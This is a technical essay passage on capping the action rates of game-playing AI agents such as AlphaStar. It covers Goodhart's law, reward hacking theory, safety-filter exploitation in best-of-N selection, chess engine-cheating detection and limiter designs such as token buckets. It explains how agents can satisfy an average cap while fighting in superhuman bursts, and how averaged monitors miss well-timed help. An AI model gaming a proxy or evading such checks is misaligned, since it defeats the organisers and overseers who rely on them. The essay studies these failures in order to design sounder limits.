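ARC Prize's rules count only moves that affect the game as actions, not reasoning or tool use, so an agent can replace actions with computation. The agent in *OPINE-World* writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against everything seen so far and uses it to plan. In the game m0r0, it needed 259 actions, compared with a human reference of 1,107. The researchers recorded 174 hours of this model-building over 25 games, or about seven hours a game. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about one every ten minutes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another agent, Retrodict, which must propose a rule that explains its recorded history before it takes any more actions.

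The human testers could also think before acting, but they had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They received a fixed fee plus five dollars for each game they solved, so they had a reason to hurry but little reason to save actions. OpenAI notes that the models aren't told how they will be scored either, but people who build agents for the benchmark know the scoring rule and can design for it.

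Memory also affects the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the software connecting it to them discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it.

ARC Prize leaves computation out of the score because it wants to measure how much experience an agent needs to learn a game, and it reports the cost of each run separately. The action count works well for that purpose. In one configuration, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is good evidence that it needed less experience. To find out whether the model also reasons better than people from the same experience, ARC Prize would have to give its human testers a notebook, a computer and much more than ten minutes a game.

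## Why the average stops standing for human ability

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference about monetary targeting, the policy of steering an economy by controlling the money supply. The policy relied on relationships that economists had found in past data, and Goodhart remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Goodhart's law is now best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

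Goodhart's own wording suits an average cap better. A designer who caps the mean relies on the relationship between a player's mean action rate and the rate he can reach in a fight, and uses the first to control the second. The mean isn't a target in the ordinary sense, because nobody rewards an agent for reaching 180 APM.

### Mean and peak in human players

A person's mean rate is a rough guide to his peak because the same hands and the same attention limit both. A strong player has to keep acting, so his mean isn't far below his peak. If he did idle, he couldn't save up the speed, since nobody can rest for nine minutes and then give 700 accurate orders in the tenth minute.

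Suppose that every good player's mean APM is at least 60% of their peak in fights. A player with a mean of 180 then has a peak of at most 300. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar also had a mean of 180, but this was 36% of its peak of 495. An agent that can issue one command per frame could bring the ratio down to 13%, so an agent's mean is not a useful guide to its peak.

The 60% is an assumption, and it is hard to find good data on both quantities for the same group of players. Korzekwa's figures give a rough idea. Most of his tournament professionals had combat peaks of 0.7 to 1.3 times MaNa's mean, while AlphaStar's peak was 2.75 times its own mean. The relationship also holds only for useful commands, since rapid-fire keys and needless clicks can raise a mean without making a player faster in a fight.

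### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a goal and its proxy can break down: causal, extremal, regressional and adversarial.

The causal variant, in which someone intervenes on a proxy that is only indirectly connected to the goal, best fits a cap on averages. In people, the limits of hand and attention keep both the mean and the peak modest. A rule that lowers an agent's mean to a human level doesn't impose those limits, so its peak can still be high. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without changing what they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Even if informative answers tend to be long, a model doesn't write better answers just by learning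 to write longer ones.

In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. A capped agent fits this only in part, because its timing lies outside the human range but its mean of 180 APM is ordinary and would pass a check against that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the variant more broadly, as optimisation that leaves the region where the correlation exists, and a capped agent clearly fits that description.

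In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for high measurements also selects for large errors. If true speed and measurement error vary equally among players, a player who measures 100 APM above the average is about 50 above it in true speed. This applies to an organiser who ranks human players by APM, but it doesn't explain AlphaStar's bursts, which resulted from training rather than measurement error.

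The harm from selection depends on how large the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a bell curve, selection has only a weak Goodhart effect. If very large errors are common enough, then among the top values of the measure, a higher value can go with a worse result on the goal. Human hands can't produce very large gaps between mean and peak, while an agent's gaps are limited only by the software.

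In the adversarial variant, the agent's goals differ from the regulator's, though the agent need not be malicious. The organiser wants a fair contest, while the agent is rewarded for winning. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator adds an incentive to what the agent already wants. The agent then changes another cause, which the regulator overlooked because it had been constant or unobserved. The Lagrangian method of training has this structure, since it subtracts a penalty for each command from the reward for winning. The overlooked cause is the timing of commands, which varies much less among people than it can in a program.

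*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a model that actively manipulates its proxy. The researchers didn't think the models of 2022 could do that. An agent can learn to fight in bursts without that kind of strategy. A developer who knows the rule and tunes an agent to it is a clearer example of an adversary.

### Why training presses on a constraint

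One could object that Goodhart's law shouldn't apply to a constraint, because an agent that maximises its wins and merely stays under the cap has no reason to distort the mean. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes a similar general argument for constrained Markov decision processes. It argues that because they keep the objective separate from safety, an agent can't exploit its reward function to score well through harmful behaviour.

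A cost limit stops an agent from winning more only by increasing what the cost function measures. If the cost is the number of commands, an agent at the limit can't issue more commands to win more games, but it can still improve anything the cost function leaves out, including the timing and accuracy of each command. Training favours any change that wins more games at the same cost, such as moving commands from quiet minutes into fights.

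*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes sound constraints and an unreliable reward, and points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. Capped game agents usually have the opposite problem, because the designer does want to reward winning and the constraint is what fails. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed from those where the designer left a limit implicit, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Designers usually fix the second kind by enforcing the missing limit. AlphaStar's designers limited short bursts of orders, but did not specify that a burst of accurate orders should be no faster than a human's.

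In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) calculate how strongly selection can exploit a faulty constraint on a language model. The system generates N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The filter occasionally accepts an unsafe answer. If unsafe answers dominate the very highest scores, the system becomes almost certain to return one as N grows, however rarely the filter errs.

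The formula for repeated attempts at an olympiad problem also applies to a developer who trains many agents, discards those that exceed the average cap and enters the strongest of the rest. Suppose that the cap works as intended for 99 agents in 100, but the remaining one keeps to the cap while fighting at superhuman speed, and that such an agent beats all the others. The chance that the developer enters one is then 5% with five agents, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

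This result assumes that the attempts are independent. Reinforcement learning builds each version of an agent on the last, so the formula doesn't cover it. Reinforcement learning is probably better at finding ways round the limit, because it can build on a slight tendency to fight in bursts instead of having to find a complete burst strategy by chance.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

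J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

J₁ is the expected total of the true reward, and J₂ is the expected total of the proxy reward. Policy π has a higher J₂ than π′ but a lower J₁. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete because it omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks a result above one the owner likes better. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

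To apply the definition to a cap, let J₁ be minus the number of seconds a player spends fighting at more than 450 accurate orders a minute, and let J₂ be minus the number of commands. Judging by one game, AlphaStar and MaNa form a hackable pair, because AlphaStar gave fewer commands than MaNa but spent more time fighting above that rate.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs are nearly unavoidable for a flexible agent. If a set of policies includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if one is constant or both rank all the policies identically. This is because each J is a linear function of how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions don't rise in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal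 policies doesn't help, because a nearly optimal policy usually stays nearly optimal after a small change.

A designer therefore can't fix the problem by choosing a cleverer total, unless that total ranks policies exactly as fast fighting does.

The theorem is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, where some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' expected action counts must not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line when each policy mixes the same slow and fast play in different proportions. Along a line, a linear measure can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so two measures that both vary must rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

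That degenerate case suggests why mean APM works fairly well for people. If human players differed only in overall speed, they would lie roughly along such a line, and ranking them by mean APM would give the same order as ranking them by peak APM. An agent that can change its timing independently of its speed leaves that line, so its mean APM is no longer a reliable guide to its peak.

The theorem doesn't show that every cap fails, because it concerns complete rankings and a cap only separates allowed policies from forbidden ones. A cap works if every policy it allows is acceptable. An extremely low cap could achieve this, since a limit of 40 commands a match would prevent AlphaStar's burst of 42, but nobody could play StarCraft that way. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They recommend restricting the set of policies or limiting optimisation,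 and mention constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to relying on a reward alone.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking by comparing a trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is also easier to adapt to a cap, because the organiser can check whether mean and peak speed correlate in human matches, and then whether the agent fights faster than those humans.

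### Conditions under which an average cap works

An average cap can be adequate if there is little optimisation. In the example above, a developer who trains five agents and enters the best has only a 5% chance of entering the exceptional one. That is no reassurance if a programmer writes fast fighting into the agent by hand, because the programmer has then done the optimising.

The cap is also safer if the agent stays close to human behaviour. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Let κ be the share of matches with superhuman bursts among those that a reference policy plays within the cap. Let C be the average, over the agent's own matches, of how many times likelier the agent is than the reference to produce them. An agent that also keeps to the cap plays a share P of matches with such bursts, where

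|P − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

If κ is 1% and C is 2, P is at most about 11%. If C is 1, the agent behaves exactly like the reference and P is 1%. Staying close to the reference therefore limits how much selection can magnify a fault in the rule, but it doesn't remove the fault.

Real human matches contain no superhuman bursts, so if the reference were a perfect model of human play, κ and P would both be 0. A model trained to imitate recorded matches is less reliable. It must reproduce what the commands do as well as how many there are, because much of a human burst is repeated tapping. Even a KL penalty, which discourages an agent from drifting away from a reference policy, can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

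Even strong optimisation does little harm if commands are worth about the same at all times, as they may be in a slow management game. A designer can partly test this by training an agent without a cap and checking whether it speeds up at critical moments. If it never exceeds human peak rates, an average cap is probably enough.

### Average centipawn loss in chess

Chess arbiters face a similar problem when a player secretly consults an engine, a program far stronger than any human. The player gains most from this help in a few difficult positions. Arbiters have long used averages to detect such help. One is average centipawn loss, the mean amount, in hundredths of a pawn, by which an engine rates a player's moves below the best available ones.

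Suppose a player loses an average of 25 centipawns per move over 40 moves, or 1,000 in total, including two errors of 150 each. If he had found the best move both times, the total would be 700 and the average 17.5. Those two moves could easily have decided the game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) reports that in games between engines, an engine aided on two moves per game scored about 0.71 on average, where equal opponents would average 0.5.

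A fall from 25 to 17.5 centipawns is within normal variation. Even if the other 38 moves all lost the same amount, the losses in the original game would have a standard deviation of about 29 centipawns. If moves vary independently, the average over 40 moves has a standard deviation of about 29/√40, or 4.5. The improvement of 7.5 is less than 1.7 standard deviations, so an honest player could match it on a good day.

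Estimates based on whole tournaments also vary a great deal. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* estimates playing strength from the moves at a 1979 tournament in Montreal, where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place with 12 points from 18 games. It estimates Karpov's rating at 2625, give or take 155 points, and Tal's at 2730, give or take 185. Karpov's official rating was actually higher than Tal's, at 2705 to 2615.

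### Regan's method

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan designed the statistical system that the international chess federation, FIDE, uses to look for cheating. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes its two stages. The first is a quick screening, which counts how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice and how many centipawns those moves lose, then compares the results with what the player's rating predicts. The resulting score has an expected value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. About one honest player in 750 scores 65 or more. Arbiters use the screening only to decide where to look.

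The full test takes hours of computation per game and considers how hard each position was. Regan's model gives every legal move a probability. In one version, if the best move has probability p₁ and another move is worse by δᵢ, the other move's probability is

pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power exp((δᵢ/s)ᶜ).

The sensitivity s describes how well the player perceives small differences between moves, and the consistency c describes how well he avoids large mistakes. The model thus predicts a probability rᵢ that a player of a given strength finds the engine's choice in position i. If mᵢ is 1 when he finds it and 0 when he doesn't, his score is

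z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

z is the number of standard deviations by which his matches exceed the prediction. Over 40 moves with every rᵢ near 0.5, the denominator is about 3.2, so two extra matches raise z by only 0.63. Pooling games makes the test more sensitive. If he gets help at the same rate, four times as many games double the expected rise in z.

Regan treats a z of 2.5 as the minimum for strong statistical support of other evidence, and 5 as the level at which statistics might be enough without other evidence. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* suggests that 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough for that.

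These thresholds are high because so many people play chess. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* reports that a z of 4 or more occurs naturally once in 31,574 results. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest ones should reach that level. The meaning of a high score also depends on how common cheating is, which Regan puts at about one player in 10,000 in face-to-face chess and nearly one in 50 online. If every cheat reached a z of 4, the odds that a player with that score had cheated would be about 3 to 1 face-to-face and more than 600 to 1 online.

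A normal score doesn't rule out cheating either. After Magnus Carlsen voiced suspicions of Hans Niemann in 2022, Regan found that Niemann's recent play was within the expected range for his rating, but Time reports that Regan was not exonerating Niemann.

### Detecting when the good moves occur

Regan's full test allows for the difficulty of the positions but then adds up the matches. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove that such a sum can't show where the good moves fell. Swapping the quality of the moves between positions, while keeping the positions in order, leaves the average loss, the number of matches and z unchanged. A player whose accuracy rises in harder positions can therefore have the same averages as an honest player, whose moves tend to get worse in them.

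Turk and Polson therefore measure the order of events as well. If cₜ is the difficulty of the position at move t and qₜ the quality of the move, they calculate

A = ½ Σ (cₜ₋₁qₜ − cₜqₜ₋₁),

which tends to be positive when good moves follow hard positions. They combine A with similar quantities and update the evidence after every game, in a way that limits the risk of ever flagging an honest player to 1%.

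They tested the method on simulated games. The table shows how often a detector ranks an aided game above an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated help | Averages only | Order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Best moves on the hardest positions, same averages | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In games calibrated to Carlsen's accuracy, the order-based detector scored only about 0.75 against the second kind of help. Over a 40-game match, it flagged every simulated player who received help on 20 of the 40 moves in each game, 79% of those helped on 12 moves and 15% of those helped on 8. Turk and Polson warn that a player the method doesn't flag isn't necessarily innocent.

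In most of these tests, the simulated help improved the move after a hard position, which is the lag A is designed to detect. Real help would presumably improve the move in the hard position itself. A trial on real games should therefore also measure the correlation between a position's difficulty and the accuracy of the move played in it, which is closer to how honest and aided play are supposed to differ.

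The organiser of a match against an AI agent has an easier task than a chess arbiter, who must infer hidden help from the quality of the moves, because a game recording with the time of every command shows how fast the agent acted in each fight. A rule can therefore limit the agent's speed over short periods instead of its average over the whole match.

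## Setting limits per window

A per-window limit caps the number of actions in every period of a set length, such as five seconds, so an agent can't save hundreds of actions in quiet minutes and use them all in one fight. The designer has to decide which actions count, how long the windows are, how many actions each one allows, and what happens to an action that exceeds the cap.

The version of AlphaStar that played on the European ladder could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions per five-second window, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

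### Which actions count

A limit of 22 actions in five seconds allows 264 actions per minute (APM), close to MaNa's average in his second game against AlphaStar. But DeepMind explains that a single AlphaStar action can select units, give them an order and choose the order's target, which the game counts as up to three actions. An agent at its limit could therefore reach 792 APM by the game's count.

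For the same reason, DeepMind tightened the limit less than it seems after the matches of December 2018. In those matches, 50 agent actions in five seconds could register as at most 1,200 APM, or only two counts per action, which suggests that the earlier agent needed a separate action to select its units. If so, the maximum on the game's counter fell by about a third, from 1,200 to 792 APM, although the number of agent actions allowed fell by more than half.

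DeepMind also counted camera movements, which the game's counter doesn't include. An agent that looks around during a battle therefore has fewer actions left for fighting.

Duplicate actions didn't count toward the limit. The paper doesn't define a duplicate, but the agent could mark an action for repetition, much as a human player holds down a key to produce a row of soldiers. This exemption seems sensible, since repeating a production order takes no aim and hardly any thought. Before exempting any type of action, a designer should work out what an agent could gain by using it without limit.

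### Fixed and sliding windows

A limiter with fixed windows divides the match into consecutive blocks of five seconds and counts the actions in each block separately. A limiter with a sliding window always counts the actions in the last five seconds. It can enforce the limit by storing the times of the last 22 actions and allowing another only when the oldest is at least five seconds old.

At 22.4 game steps per second and one action per step, 22 actions take just under a second. With a sliding window, the agent must then wait about four seconds before acting again. With fixed windows, it can take 22 actions at the end of one window and 22 at the start of the next, or 44 in about two seconds. A designer who wants to allow at most 22 actions in any five seconds therefore needs a sliding window.

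The paper doesn't state which kind of window AlphaStar had, but its data on action rates give some indication. In any five seconds, 22 actions can register as at most 792 APM. AlphaStar's highest readings were 755 and 621 with two of the game's races, but 1,192 with the third, the Zerg. Fixed windows would have allowed up to 1,584 with every race, not just the Zerg. The exemption for duplicates is a likelier explanation, because Zerg players produce soldiers in large batches with repeated orders. The readings may also cover periods shorter than five seconds, when either kind of window would allow a higher rate.

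### A window limit is still an average

A limit of 22 actions in five seconds caps an average, just as 180 APM over a match does. The agent can still do nothing for four seconds and play at 1,344 APM for the fifth. But it can save at most 22 actions for a burst, while the match-long limit lets it save hundreds. The shorter window restricts the agent meaningfully if the decisive moments last five seconds or more. It does little if a fight depends on half a second in which one player disables several enemy units, because the agent can take 11 accurate actions in that time.

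AlphaStar's delays may have slowed such bursts. About 110 milliseconds passed between the agent observing a frame and acting on it. If it had to finish one decision before starting the next, it could take about nine actions a second, and 22 actions would take 2.4 seconds. The paper doesn't say whether decisions could overlap. The delay came from the network and from computation, so a faster computer would have shortened it. The agent trained without this delay.

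AlphaStar also chose when to observe the game again, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. That allows 13 or 14 actions in five seconds, well below the limit. But because the agent chose each wait, it could wait much less than the average in a fight.

A short window needs a longer one as well, because an agent could otherwise reach its limit in every short window of the match. At 22 actions every five seconds, it would take 2,640 in ten minutes. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that AlphaStar also had longer windows, to keep its average rate reasonable. He didn't give their lengths, and the paper's description of the limits doesn't either.

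### Minimum gaps and token buckets

A minimum gap prevents bursts by making the agent wait a set time after each action. With a gap of five game steps, or 223 milliseconds, the agent can take about 269 actions a minute. This is almost the same rate as AlphaStar's limit, but the agent can never take more than five actions in one second. The gap also prevents the agent from pressing two or three keys in quick succession, which human players sometimes do. A minimum gap suits actions that always take a person some time, such as accurate clicks on distant targets.

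The token bucket is a compromise between a gap and a window. The agent has a bucket that holds at most σ tokens and receives ρ new ones each second. Every action uses up a token, the agent can't act without one, and new tokens are lost when the bucket is full. At the start of any period the bucket contains at most σ tokens, and over s seconds it receives at most ρs more. So any period of length s holds at most

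σ + ρs

actions. Rene Cruz used this bound in *A Calculus for Network Delay* (1991) to describe traffic entering a computer network. Engineers needed to know how long messages might have to wait, and a sender's average rate couldn't tell them, because messages sent in a burst have to queue.

Suppose a designer wants to allow 180 APM in the long run and 300 APM over five seconds. The long-run rate sets ρ to 3 tokens a second. Five seconds at 300 APM is 25 actions, so σ + 5 × 3 = 25 and σ is 10. This still allows 13 actions in one second. To prevent that, the designer can add another bucket with σ = 2 and ρ = 6, and require a token from both buckets for every action.

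| Period | Most actions with the first bucket | Most actions with both | Rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11 | 5 | 600 APM |
| 1 second | 13 | 8 | 480 APM |
| 5 seconds | 25 | 25 | 300 APM |
| 15 seconds | 55 | 55 | 220 APM |
| 60 seconds | 190 | 190 | 190 APM |

With a token bucket, an agent that has emptied its bucket in a burst can still play at 180 APM. With a sliding window of 25 actions in five seconds, an agent that uses all 25 in the first second or so can do nothing for almost four seconds, even if its opponent attacks. No human player is ever locked out like this, so the token bucket is closer to how people tire and recover.

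The other rules are special cases of the bucket. A minimum gap between actions is a bucket that holds only one token. A rule that the match average so far may never exceed c is a bucket that starts empty, fills at rate c and never overflows, which is why an agent can save up so many actions under it.

### How many windows to use

Let H(s) be the largest number of actions that good human players take in any period of s seconds. Ideally, an agent would never exceed H(s) for any s, but a designer can check only some window lengths. If each window is twice as long as the one before and is capped at the human maximum for its length, the agent can't take more than 2H(s) actions in any period of s seconds, for any s between the shortest and longest window lengths.

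Suppose a period's length s lies between two neighbouring windows, w and 2w. The period fits inside a window of length 2w, so it holds at most H(2w) actions. A period of 2w consists of two periods of w, so H(2w) is at most 2H(w). Since w is no longer than s, H(w) is no larger than H(s), and the period therefore holds at most 2H(s) actions.

Nine windows are enough to cover everything from a quarter of a second to 64 seconds in this way. Two token buckets are simpler, since together they need only four numbers, and they are usually close enough.

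### Calibrating the caps

Human rates are useful for setting a cap only if the designer measures them in the agent's own unit. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) converted 1.4 million recorded StarCraft II games, played by people in the top 22% of the ladder, into the format its agents use. It kept only the game steps at which a player acted, which made the recordings 12 times shorter, so these players acted about once every 12 steps, or 9.3 times in five seconds. If AlphaStar's limit counts actions in roughly the same way, it allows about 2.4 times their average rate. A designer could also take peak rates from such recordings.

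The cap depends heavily on which human peaks it is based on. In Korzekwa's analysis for AI Impacts, professionals peaked at 550 to 600 APM outside combat and usually at 200 to 350 APM in combat. A cap based on the first range allows 46 to 50 actions in five seconds, while one based on the second allows 17 to 29. The highest human rates are even less suitable. In the ladder data published with AlphaStar, the highest human rate in Zerg games was 4,199 APM, which almost certainly came from a held-down key, but an agent with that allowance could give 350 separate orders in five seconds.

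Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar never acted at a rate the team considered statistically too high compared with good players. The site noted that such comparisons don't account for the actions people waste by repeating commands.

A cap based on combat peaks is better for fights but can be too strict elsewhere, since an agent may harmlessly give many orders at its base. The designer could set a lower cap during fights, but would then have to define when a fight begins, which Korzekwa found difficult even while watching recordings. It is easier to apply two caps at once, one near the general human peak for all actions and one near the combat peak for orders aimed at a particular unit or point.

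The right limit within the combat range depends on its purpose. Korzekwa argues that 215 APM, the lowest combat peak he found for a winning professional, would be a reasonable limit for an agent, since people can succeed at the highest level without exceeding it. That limit suits measuring strategy, but a contest in which speed is part of the game needs one nearer the top of the range.

All these figures are on the game's scale, where one of AlphaStar's actions can count as up to three. On that scale, 215 APM amounts to about six agent actions in five seconds if each counts as three, or 18 if each counts as one. AlphaStar's limit of 22 could therefore be stricter than a professional's combat peak or more than twice as high, depending on which actions the agent takes. In the ladder recordings that Korzekwa looked at, the agent peaked at 380 APM, outside combat. This is good evidence that it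 fought at much closer to human speed than before, but it comes from a few matches and doesn't show how fast the rule allowed the agent to play.

Korzekwa had more confidence in a limit that DeepMind reached by trial, with professionals watching the agent or playing against it, than in one that somebody had just thought up. DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard employees when it developed its limits. Their judgement is a useful check on the numbers, especially because an expert can notice an unfair combination of speed and accuracy that a count of actions would not show. This check is less useful if the agent keeps training afterwards, because the agent may find a new use for the same allowance.

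### What tight limits cost

A designer who adds many caps will sometimes forbid play that any good human could produce. Suppose a good player exceeds each cap in one five-second window out of 1,000. A ten-minute match has 120 such windows, so the player would break a single cap in about 11% of matches. With five caps, the player would break at least one in 45% of matches if the breaches were independent. The true figure would be lower, because a player who is very fast over five seconds is probably also fast over ten. It would still be well above 11% if the caps covered different kinds of action.

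DeepMind had a good way to test this, which was to make a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games play against itself under various limits. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the limit of 22 didn't affect its performance. A limit that doesn't weaken an agent imitating humans is unlikely to obstruct ordinary human play, at least at the agent's level of skill.

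The researchers also trained agents under stricter and looser limits, on one map and with one race. On their rating scale, where an agent that never acts scores 0, agents reached 1,540 under the normal limit, 1,536 under half of it, 1,419 under a quarter and 1,145 under a tenth. If halving the limit meant about 11 actions in five seconds, the agent played almost as well at a rate only slightly above the average of the human players in the later dataset. DeepMind could apparently have chosen a much stricter limit with little loss of strength, although the result might differ in the full game.

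Doubling the limit lowered the rating to 1,411. The researchers suggest the agent may then have spent its training refining its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. TLO similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's earlier play was "a little bit degenerate", because the agent often favoured a single type of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very soon after the team introduced the restrictions.

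### What happens to excess actions

A limiter can drop an excess action, delay it until the limit allows it, or prevent the agent from choosing it. Network engineers call the first method policing and the second shaping.

Dropping actions is the most reliable method for an organiser, because it works on any agent and needs no cooperation from its developer. But an agent that doesn't detect that the game ignored an order may continue as if its units had moved. In training, the learning method may also attribute whatever happened next to the dropped order.

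Holding actions avoids the loss but delays them. An attack order that waits two seconds for a token may arrive after the target has gone. The designer can limit the delay by dropping any order that has waited longer than, say, half a second.

Masking stops an agent from choosing actions that the game will ignore, so training gives it accurate feedback. The agent's neural network usually gives each possible action a probability. A mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they again add up to one. Suppose the network gives 60% to attacking, 30% to moving and 10% to waiting. If the agent has no targeted attacks left but may still move, the mask changes these to 0%, 75% and 25%. If it has no actions left at all, waiting gets 100%. But masking happens inside the agent's own software, so an organiser who relies on it has to trust the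 developer. It is safer to train with a mask and also use an independent limiter in the match.

Mathieu and colleagues explain that every action in AlphaStar's interface has seven parts, including a delay, which is the number of game steps until the agent next observes and acts. The game uses this number to skip the steps in between. Such an interface makes it easy to enforce a minimum gap between actions by masking every shorter delay.

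When an agent chooses its own delay, training can also adjust its timing directly. For some of their agents, Mathieu and colleagues improved only the type of action and the delay, and copied the other five parts from a model of human play. One of these agents won 98% of its games against a built-in opponent, compared with 88% for an agent that imitated humans throughout. The experiment changed both parts together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from timing. But a designer should expect an agent that chooses its delays to learn when to be fast, and should set the shortest permitted delay accordingly.

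### Letting the agent see its remaining budget

An agent can plan better if the designer includes the number of actions it has left in its observations. An agent without memory, like most of those in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, can't count its own recent actions, so without this number it may start a fight when it has few actions left.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed this idea for constrained Markov decision processes. Their agent starts with a budget d. At each step t it observes the state sₜ of its environment together with a number zₜ, which tracks the remaining budget:

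z₀ = d, and then zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

Here l is the cost of action aₜ, and γ is the discount factor for costs. A cap on commands needs no discounting, so γ is 1 and zₜ falls by one with every command. If zₜ drops below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty from then on, though in practice the researchers use a large finite one.

Sootla and colleagues require every run to stay within the budget with probability one, rather than limiting the expected cost. They prove that, under mild conditions, the problem with a finite penalty satisfies the Bellman equation, the basis of most reinforcement learning. The best policy then depends only on the current state and the remaining budget, and ordinary training methods can search for it. As the penalty grows, the value of the best policy approaches that of the best policy under an infinite penalty. A trained network only approximates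 the best policy, so the match still needs a limiter despite the guarantee.

If each training episode starts with a different budget, one agent learns to play under all of them. A designer calibrating the agent can then try several caps without training a new agent for each.

For a fair contest, however, a match-wide budget in this form is no better than any other total. It may even make bursts more effective. If V(s, z) is the best result that the agent can expect from state s with z commands left, the price of an action at that moment is

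V(s, z) − V(s, z − 1),

and an agent that sees its budget can learn how this price changes during a match. It can hold back exactly as much as the next fight requires.

The same idea is safer with a token bucket. The agent observes its current number of tokens, so it can plan, but it can't save more than σ of them. The bucket is also the easiest limit to describe to an agent, because the agent needs only the token count. With a fixed window, it needs the number of actions left and the time until the next window, and with a sliding window it needs the times of all its recent actions, which would be up to 22 numbers for AlphaStar.

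If a limiter blocks every action for which there is no token, the agent can't break the rule, and the tokens become an ordinary part of the game, like ammunition. This setup doesn't need the proof by Sootla and colleagues, which doesn't carry over directly because they assume that a budget can only shrink, whereas a bucket refills.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends this approach to problems that never end, with rewards averaged over unlimited time. A cap on a cost averaged in the same way would be little use in a contest, because a burst of any finite length leaves the average unchanged.

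### The theory of window objectives

Computer scientists have studied windows more abstractly in games on graphs. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a marker along the edges of a finite graph. Each edge carries a number, and the first player tries to keep the long-run average of these numbers on the right side of a threshold. The player can succeed despite bad stretches of any length, as long as good ones make up for them later. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen, Mickael Randour and Jean-François Raskin therefore proposed a stricter objective in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*.

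In terms of commands, let xₜ be the number of commands at step t, c the permitted average per step and L the maximum window length. The objective requires that for every starting step i there is some length l, no greater than L, for which

(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + … + xᵢ₊ₗ₋₁) / l ≤ c.

The average counted from any step of the game must come down to c or below within L steps. One variant requires this only from some point in the game onwards. Another requires it only for some L, rather than for an L fixed in advance.

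The formal definition is weaker than a sliding cap, because the average has to fall to c at some point within the window, not necessarily at its end. With AlphaStar's figures, L is 112 steps, or five seconds, and c is 22/112. An agent can spread 17 commands over 3.9 seconds, which brings the average down to c, and then issue 22 more in one second. If it then waits four seconds, it meets the objective at every starting step, even though it issued 39 commands in under five seconds. A sliding cap would have stopped it at 22. A designer who borrows the formal definition should therefore check that it forbids the bursts that matter.

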